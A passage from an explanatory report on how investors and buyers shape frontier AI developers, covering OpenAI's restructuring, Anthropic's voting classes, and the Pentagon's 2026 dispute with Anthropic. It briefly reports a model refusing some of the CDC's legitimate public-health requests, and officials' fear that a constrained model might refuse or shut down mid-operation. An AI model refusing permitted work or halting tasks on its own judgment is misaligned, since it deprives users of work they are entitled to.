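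## Investors: the case that capital sets the terms

Developers also have to pay for the automation that may weaken their staff's position. Anthropic has to spend $70 billion on computing within twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*), and neither it nor OpenAI earns nearly enough to cover all its commitments. People who think investors have the most influence over developers conclude that whoever covers the shortfall can set conditions on the money. An investor who backs out of a funding round can leave a company unable to pay for a data center, which is a larger loss than the work of one researcher who resigns.

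Investors can influence a developer in three ways. Before they invest, they can write conditions into the deal. If they own voting shares, they can vote at shareholder meetings, and some also negotiate the right to choose a director. Large shareholders can talk to management in private, where both sides know that the investor could later sell, vote against the board or decline to invest in the next funding round.

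### The conditions on OpenAI's money

The largest change came at OpenAI, where it resulted from conditions on new money. From 2019, a nonprofit controlled the OpenAI business that took investors' money. The business capped investors' returns, at 100 times their stake for the first investors, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, which showed investors that the directors could act without consulting them.

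In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors received convertible notes, which are loans that would turn into shares once OpenAI completed a restructuring to remove the cap on profits. If it did not do so within two years, the investors could ask for their money back. That December OpenAI announced that it would turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It explained that investors putting in such large sums "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness."

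SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a tighter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Counting the notes, $26.6 billion, about twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue, now depended on the restructuring.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, giving investors ordinary shares with no cap on their profits. The nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above the old caps for about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment by the end of December. The claim the nonprofit gave up could have become far more valuable than its stake, and the company spent most of a year negotiating, partly with Microsoft, whose consent it needed. The investors' influence is unusually easy to establish because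 they put their demand in a contract with a deadline and a penalty, and OpenAI publicly gave their wishes as a reason for the change.

The investors didn't get everything OpenAI had first proposed. Its December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who set conditions of their own. The nonprofit still appoints the board. SoftBank paid anyway, so it presumably cared more about uncapped returns than about who chose the directors.

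None of this was a demand for safety. A similar clause could have halved SoftBank's investment unless an outside assessor had tested OpenAI's next model, but no investor in a large OpenAI or Anthropic round is publicly known to have asked for anything like that. Investors have little reason to, because if a test delays a release, their own stake loses value, while the benefit of a safer model is spread across everyone. A sought-after developer can also turn to a less demanding investor. In the 2024 round, OpenAI itself asked its investors not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI.

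Founders have sometimes asked for safeguards when investors did not. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly required an ethics board and a ban on military use as conditions of the sale. They could insist because Google wanted the company and did not yet own it. By 2026, however, Google was selling Gemini to the Pentagon.

OpenAI's planned stock listing could give investors another chance to change its structure. If the current structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

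### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a listed company can make requests without offering it new money. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, anyone who has held at least $25,000 of the company's voting stock for one year, $15,000 for two or $2,000 for three can submit a proposal of up to 500 words. The company must print it in the documents it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for "ordinary business" matters like product pricing. The board adds a recommendation, nearly always to vote no.

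Most shareholder proposals ask for a report, since a resolution that orders the directors to do something may be improper under state law, which leaves the running of the company to them. The board can ignore even a majority vote, but Attanayake (2026) observes in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that companies can still feel pressure to take proposals seriously. They feel it mainly because the same shareholders elect the directors.

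Support for AI-related proposals has varied widely:

| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data to train AI | About 36% |
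| Microsoft, 2025 | An assessment of human rights risks from data centers in countries such as Saudi Arabia | Over 27% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on whether its checks prevent customers from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Over 26% |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet understate how much support the proposals had among other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the votes at Meta through shares with ten votes each, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half at Alphabet in the same way. A proposal that Zuckerberg opposes gets only 26 percent even if two-thirds of the other votes support it. The proponents of the 2024 Meta proposal calculated that it had won more than half of the votes outside his control. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so their results are a better guide to investors' opinions, and Amazon's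 10 percent was a poor result.

The votes at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet led to no clear change in practice. Amazon's board had opposed the committee. The law professors Fan and Nguyen have since proposed that corporate law require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety, so shareholders would no longer decide the question. In January 2025, a little over seven months after its vote, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking program, moving away from what the proposal's supporters wanted. Alphabet's most notable policy change in the year after its vote was removing its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

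In 2021 Microsoft agreed to commission an independent review of how its contracts with police and immigration agencies affect human rights, and in return a group of investors withdrew a shareholder proposal. Such deals let the company avoid an embarrassing vote and give the investors a commitment they could not have won by voting. Because withdrawn proposals never go to a vote, vote tallies leave out some of what proposals achieve.

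A Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, is the lead sponsor of the latest shareholder proposal at Microsoft. The order wants Microsoft to report on whether customers such as armies misuse its technology, and shareholders are due to vote on December 8, 2026. According to *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting the proposal from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, the 56 filers own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million among the previous year's filers. That is a tiny fraction of a company worth trillions, so the filers rely on larger investors to vote with them.

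In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of its second review of the Israeli military's use of its cloud. The review found that the military was storing mass surveillance data there. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complain that the summary doesn't explain the review's methods or specific findings, and that its promised next steps have no dates. They also say Microsoft ordered the review only after the press reported the misuse. The 2025 vote may have made publication more likely, but the press reports were probably the main cause.

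According to the same statement, 56 percent of investors other than insiders voted for a human rights assessment at Palantir. Like the Meta vote, this shows that a proposal can win support from most outside investors and still fall short of an overall majority.

### The right to make proposals

US regulators are making even these advisory votes harder to obtain. In the past, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff whether they would object. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving their view on most such requests for the coming season. A company could then exclude a proposal on its own judgment, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to sue.

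In September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed abolishing the federal rule on shareholder proposals. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave such proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. It would also let management cast absent shareholders' votes in more cases when someone raises a proposal at the meeting that the company left out of its materials. Shareholders could opt out for their own shares.

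Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report that lawsuits could delay the plan and that some investors fear states will compete to offer companies the most protection. Texas has already begun with a 2025 law that lets listed companies there require shareholders who submit proposals to hold $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the votes, and to seek support from holders of about two-thirds of the voting power. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation.

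According to Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, whatever the SEC does. Shareholders can hold the company to that promise, but they would need a new one for 2028.

### Who can vote on what at Anthropic

Before investors bought into Anthropic, its founders arranged not to be outvoted. The registration for its share sale took effect on November 18, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and the sale closed two days later. Anthropic put the final proceeds at $93.5 billion, more than the $81.3 billion first reported, because the banks running the sale used an option to buy extra shares. About $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of stock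 in a private sale at the same price.

The preliminary prospectus of October 26 divides the company's common stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
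| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which has the single share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the single share | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class F share follows the majority of the seven founders, so any four of them can decide its vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Issuing more stock does not dilute it. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so if they agree, their combined voting power exceeds 50.1 percent. These Class A shares make up a little under a tenth of the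 company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their holding, which would leave the group with about 2 percent of Anthropic and control of the vote.

Suppose an investor proposes that Anthropic delay every new model until an outside assessor has published a report on it. Amazon and Google cannot vote for the proposal with their Class N shares. If all Class A shareholders vote yes and four founders vote no, the proposal gets 49.9 percent of the vote and fails. Employees cannot make up the difference, because their Class E shares carry no vote on ordinary proposals.

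Class A holders would decide the result only if the founders could not reach a majority. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split three to three, the Class F votes must be cast in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 60 percent of Class A votes favor the delay, 60 percent of Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining.

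The trust has no vote on the proposal, but it could matter more than all the shareholders, because directors can order a delay and the trust chooses most of them. Its four trustees (a fifth seat is empty) are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Their influence is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasizes that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. An outsider who wanted the delay would have to persuade either the existing board or the trustees, who could appoint directors who favored it.

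Investors had more formal power before the listing. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected one of seven directors (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). A large enough majority of stockholders could also override the trust, and the required majority was to grow over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, describes this power as a safeguard for stockholders. Now the founders and the trust can together elect every director. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them, which would make the Class E vote more important than it looks.

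Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. New investors did not resist much. Anthropic first offered the shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83, after warning buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any vote. Such terms have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors who accept a weak vote have not usually lost money.

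Founder control can protect safety work as well as block demands for it. People familiar with Anthropic's supervoting plan told The Information that it was meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Shareholders would face the same 50.1 percent voting majority whether they wanted a faster release or a slower one.

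The listing did give small investors one new way to challenge the directors. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose if together they own 2 percent of the company, which would be about $30 billion of Anthropic stock. Once a company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough. Such a suit would probably fail, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that isn't plainly unreasonable.

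### Private pressure

Large shareholders often prefer a meeting to a vote. A fund that manages retirement savings may own several percent of a company for decades, and in a meeting its staff can ask detailed questions without embarrassing anyone. An index fund can't sell in protest because it has to own every company in its index, so companies take these meetings seriously in large part because the fund could vote against their directors.

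In February 2025, the SEC's staff made it riskier for large funds to threaten to vote against directors. Funds that own more than 5 percent of a company can file a short disclosure form if they don't seek to influence control. The staff said a fund might lose this privilege if it pressured management, for example by making its support for a director depend on a change of policy. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest fund managers, briefly paused their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

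The best-known investor coalition on AI has had some success with an easier request, that technology companies publish principles for ethical AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social performance, has coordinated the coalition since 2022. It found such principles at 52 of 200 companies in 2023 and at 71 a year later. Some of the 19 additional companies would have published them anyway, since ChatGPT had made AI a public issue and the European Union was passing a law on it. Most of the 19 were also not frontier developers. Google, Microsoft and Meta already had principles, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders for the coalition to organize.

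In the clearest known case of private pressure on a frontier developer, investors pushed for compromise. Reuters reported in March 2026 that they were urging Anthropic to calm its dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Dario Amodei discussed the dispute with major backers, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and some investors approached their own contacts in the Trump administration.

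Anthropic became more conciliatory in tone, and Amodei apologized for a leaked memo that had criticized the administration. Investors may have encouraged that. But the company kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and sued the Pentagon. Its investors had much to lose if customers left, yet they could not credibly threaten to cut off its funding, because others wanted to buy in. Anthropic raised money in February at a valuation of $380 billion, and in May, with the lawsuit still running, it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. An investor who sold in March, whether in protest at the company's stance or because they thought Anthropic was too careless, would have missed most of that gain and had little effect on the company.

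## Government and business buyers: the case that customers decide

People who think customers have the most influence over AI developers point out that a customer pays every month and can stop, while an investor has little influence after paying for shares. A buyer can write a safety demand into a contract, check whether the developer meets it, and switch to a competitor if the developer refuses. The threat is plausible at Anthropic because businesses supply most of its revenue, and many of them can cut back at short notice.

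A court can also enforce a contract, unlike a petition or an advisory vote. But buyers choose what to demand, and in the best-known case so far, a customer of a frontier developer wanted fewer limits on what the AI could do.

### How a buyer makes a demand

A procurement officer, who buys on an organization's behalf, can first decide which companies are eligible to sell. US agencies normally buy cloud services only from companies that have passed FedRAMP, a federal security review, and they require more for secret work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Developers take eligibility rules seriously because they can't earn anything from that buyer until they meet them.

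The officer can then put requirements into the contract. A hospital might require its supplier to report a security breach within 72 hours, or to give 60 days' notice before replacing the model behind a diagnostic tool. These clauses work best when they specify an action, a deadline and a penalty.

Buyers can also ask for documents, such as an auditor's report or a model card (a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and test results). Most buyers can't repeat the tests. They rely on the documents mainly because a seller that lies in them risks a lawsuit.

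Finally, the officer can end the contract. US agencies can usually do this "for convenience", meaning even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, and pay only for work already done and the cost of winding down. Private companies negotiate their own terms. The threat is stronger when the buyer could soon manage without the product. A company that has built its customer service around one model must adjust and retest everything before it can switch.

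### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and for two years accepted two limits on its use. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. The terms allowed much else, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a particular use. Officials did not treat the limits as a security problem, and in July 2025 they signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

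That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law predated AI that could analyze so much data about so many people. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI. Mowshowitz called such language highly unusual in *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

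Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Using the Act would imply that Anthropic was essential, which is hard to reconcile with labeling it a danger to national security.

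Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said the Pentagon had offered concessions of its own, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). By then, employees at Google and OpenAI had urged their companies to side with Anthropic.

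On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close."

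The contract alone gave the Pentagon little leverage. It was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and Anthropic took in roughly $16 billion in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat because Hegseth was trying to stop other companies from spending money on Anthropic too, which an ordinary buyer cannot do. Anthropic estimated that the ban could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

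Anthropic still kept both limits, and the Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude. In September, Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. With several suppliers, the Pentagon will find it easier to drop the next one that refuses.

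### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She struck down the designation made under a military procurement law, stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, and rejected Hegseth's order to contractors.

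Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. The limits had been in place for two years, and no official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government also kept negotiating with the company and discussing the use of Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, which made little sense if officials feared sabotage. Officials did not show how Anthropic could commit sabotage, and no one disputed the evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government would probably appeal.

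The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other designation, which rests on a 2018 supply chain security law, and in April refused to suspend the designation. The judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses had prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). They weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military bought AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

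On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request, because the full court had overturned panel rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

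For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the contracts that the 2018 law covers, but it cannot stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. Lin wrote that it was free to do so, and her order did not require it to use Claude.

The Pentagon also had an ordinary commercial concern. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. No commander would want to make that call in the middle of an operation. But the evidence before Lin included no case in which Anthropic had stopped a use, and a supplier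 with two written limits is more predictable than one that objects case by case.

Any developer that keeps a limit the Pentagon dislikes risks the same treatment if the appeals court is right about Hegseth's motive. If Lin is right, a developer that argued less publicly might keep similar limits and at worst lose a contract.

### OpenAI's agreement and its revision

OpenAI's experience gives some support to Lin's account. On the evening of February 26, Sam Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's opposition to mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. He also said he wanted a deal, and he announced one the next day, a few hours after Trump's order.

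OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said it had three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. On March 2 it announced an addition to the surveillance wording.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, February 27 | OpenAI, from March 2 |
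|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Uses that Anthropic's policy allows | All lawful purposes | Same |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing law | Also no intentional surveillance, including with data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | Same |
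| Military intelligence agencies | Some intelligence work allowed | No separate exclusion in the published text | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| Technical control after deployment | None | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters and cleared staff | Same |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker as written than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon could change its own policy on when a human must be in control. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, but the published text gives a date only for the directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI also argued that autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon, which the contract does not provide. That is an obstacle, but a weapon with a data link might still take instructions from a model in the cloud.

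OpenAI asked for more technical control than Anthropic did. It can update its filters while the military is using the model. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told a staff meeting the government would not force OpenAI to make a model perform a task it refused. If the Pentagon's main fear was that a model might stop working during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. But OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule and presented its limits as consistent with existing law. One of its officials told the same meeting that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly with his blog posts.

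The Pentagon also needed a replacement quickly. It had just expelled the company whose model it used for its most sensitive work, and xAI, which had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, was not a full substitute. This put OpenAI in a strong position that weekend, which may be why officials agreed to stricter wording within three days.

OpenAI's reason for asking for that wording is less certain. The company said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. Altman's apology for the deal and the content of the revision suggest that criticism played a part. Critics had pointed out that the government can buy location and browsing data from private companies without a warrant, and the new clause covers purchased data. But staff, users, lawyers and journalists all objected in the same few days, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whose objections mattered most.

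The revision is a written policy rather than a documented change in practice. Outsiders cannot observe how the military uses the model. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as accidental.

### What decides the direction of a buyer's pressure

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude, but it also required each new Claude model to go through security tests and evaluations, run by the military and its cloud providers, before approval. Both demands served the Pentagon's interests, because testing protects its operations from a model that fails and limits such as a ban on surveillance restrict what its officials may do to other people.

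Other buyers also ask for safety when they would suffer the harm themselves, and resist safeguards that limit their own conduct. A bank will insist that a chatbot never reveal a client's balance, but it may object if the developer restricts how it screens loan applicants, because the applicants are the ones harmed by an unfair refusal.

Some buyers have legitimate reasons to want looser limits. A filter meant to keep information about dangerous germs from the public can also hinder people whose job is to stop epidemics. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the CDC to allow uses that suited the agency's mission.

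A customer's demands also depend on who is in charge. The Pentagon's basic interests did not change between 2024, when it started using Claude under Anthropic's limits, and January 2026, when Hegseth ordered officials to demand permission for any lawful use. In his memo, he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" in AI policy with realism. Military opinion was divided, however. Bloomberg Government reported that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, said during the dispute that no current language model belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

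A buyer can push harder when more sellers will accept its terms. Hegseth could tell Amodei about other suppliers because xAI had agreed to his terms and OpenAI and Google were negotiating. Google signed its classified deal two months later. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to either accept them or use less capable models.

### Federal rules on "unbiased" AI

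The federal government has also used its purchasing to influence the output of language models. In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order governs only federal purchases, so a developer willing to give up federal business can ignore it.

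The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, told them in December 2025 how to apply the order. At a minimum, an agency must obtain the developer's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. It can ask for more information about training and testing if the use calls for it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. New contracts must make compliance a condition, and a vendor that fails to fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

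Developers published new measurements of political bias between the order and the guidance. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than the company's earlier models on a test of roughly 500 questions. In November Anthropic released a test that compares a model's answers to matching requests from opposing political viewpoints. Anthropic's two leading models scored 94 and 95 percent for even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent.

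Anthropic did not mention the order in its announcement and said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. OpenAI had also studied political bias before the order. Both companies used their own tests, and neither test measures how much a model changed because of a purchasing rule. The order may have encouraged the companies to publish, since a good score helps them sell to agencies. Leading developers already produced most of the required documents, so complying took little extra work.

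Agencies could demand safeguards the same way. A rule that requires a model card could also require the results of tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and the name of the outside assessor who ran them. The December guidance is about bias, and federal buyers have mostly asked for other protections. In April 2025, for instance, the budget office told agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a clause giving the government the right to use AI for any lawful purpose. The clause would extend the Pentagon's demand to much of the rest of the government.

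### States and foreign governments

California's 2024 purchasing guidelines require state agencies to assess the risks of generative AI before buying it, and vendors to disclose when their products include it. On March 30, 2026, a month after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Governor Gavin Newsom told state officials to recommend new certifications for AI vendors within 120 days. Companies would have to explain how they prevent illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. Newsom also told officials to judge for themselves whether a company that the federal government calls a supply chain risk really is one.

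Public buyers in Europe can use model contract clauses for AI, which a network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems and covers risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, while a lighter version is for other systems. The clauses are voluntary, and they are better suited to a city commissioning a system to assess benefit claims than to one buying ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions. A single city has little chance of getting OpenAI to rewrite its standard terms, though a national government buying for all its ministries has a better chance.

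State and foreign purchasing rules mostly concern harm to the people an agency serves, such as a family wrongly denied a benefit. They rarely address whether a developer should delay a model that could help someone build a weapon. No frontier developer has publicly attributed a delayed release to one of these rules.

### What business customers obtain

Business customers have won clear and lasting changes in how developers handle their data. Until March 2023, OpenAI could train its models on data that companies sent through its API (the connection that lets other software use the models) unless the companies opted out. It then switched to training on this data only if the customer agreed, and set a standard limit of 30 days for keeping it. OpenAI said it made these changes after six months of feedback from API customers. JPMorgan Chase had restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in February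 2023, and Samsung banned such tools that spring after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.

Other developers offer businesses similar terms, and some customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. In 2025, the judge in the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention or ChatGPT Enterprise.

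Individual users have much weaker protection. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms to allow training on people's chats unless they opted out. It would keep data for up to five years from users who allowed training. The change did not apply to business customers, whose lawyers would have objected and whose accounts were worth far more.

Many businesses also won't buy from a supplier without a security certification. The usual one in the United States is SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a company protects its customers' data. Others are ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, a newer one for managing AI. Developers pay for these audits because one report can satisfy thousands of customers, and sales staff can send it to each new buyer instead of answering hundreds of questions.

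The demand for privacy can weaken other kinds of safety. If a developer deletes a customer's requests immediately, it cannot later search them for signs that someone used the model to plan a cyberattack. It can still screen requests as they arrive, but it may miss an attacker who splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking questions. Business customers have good reason to want their data deleted, and most of the harm from a missed attack would fall on others.

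### Why buyers seldom ask about catastrophe

A company that demands better data protection receives most of the benefit itself. If its trade secrets leak, it loses money and may face lawsuits, so its managers can justify paying more or choosing another supplier. Laws on privacy and health records often require such protection anyway. But a buyer that demands extra testing for catastrophic risk, like an investor who does so, receives only a tiny share of the benefit.

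Suppose more testing would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000. That is worth $10 million to society, but only $1,000 to a bank that would bear one ten-thousandth of the loss. If the tests delay a product that would save the bank $50,000, its procurement officer has no financial reason to ask for them, even though society would gain far more than the bank would lose.

The bank would also struggle to check the result. An accountant can verify that a developer encrypts stored data and limits who can read it, but there is no agreed test for whether a model might deceive its developers or help to cause a pandemic. The existing evidence is technical and partly secret. A clause requiring the developer to "prevent catastrophic misuse" would be hard to enforce, and the bank might learn of a breach only after a disaster.

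Buyers could reduce both problems by acting together, as the hospitals do in the Larch example. If enough large companies demanded the same outside assessment before each release, they would share the cost of specifying it, and a developer that refused would risk losing all of them. Data protection became routine in much the same way. But companies in the same industry compete, and each would be tempted to drop the demand if a rival could use the new model first.

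A government has a stronger reason than a business to ask about safety, because its own citizens would suffer in a catastrophe. It can also afford specialists to judge the evidence. That is the best argument for relying on government purchasing, and it makes the Pentagon's conduct in 2026 especially discouraging for people who rely on it. Officials there treated AI mainly as a capability they needed and saw limits on it mainly as obstacles.

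### The campaign against ChatGPT

Consumers pushed in the opposite direction from the Pentagon. In early February 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It objected at first to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump, and to the US immigration agency's use of OpenAI's technology. The Pentagon deal brought the campaign much more attention.

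The app research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295 percent on Saturday, February 28, from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of about 9 percent. New downloads fell 13 percent that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. Claude's downloads rose 51 percent on Saturday, and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Anthropic said it was signing up record numbers of users each day. Most people could switch easily because they could install another chatbot in a minute and had no contract to break.

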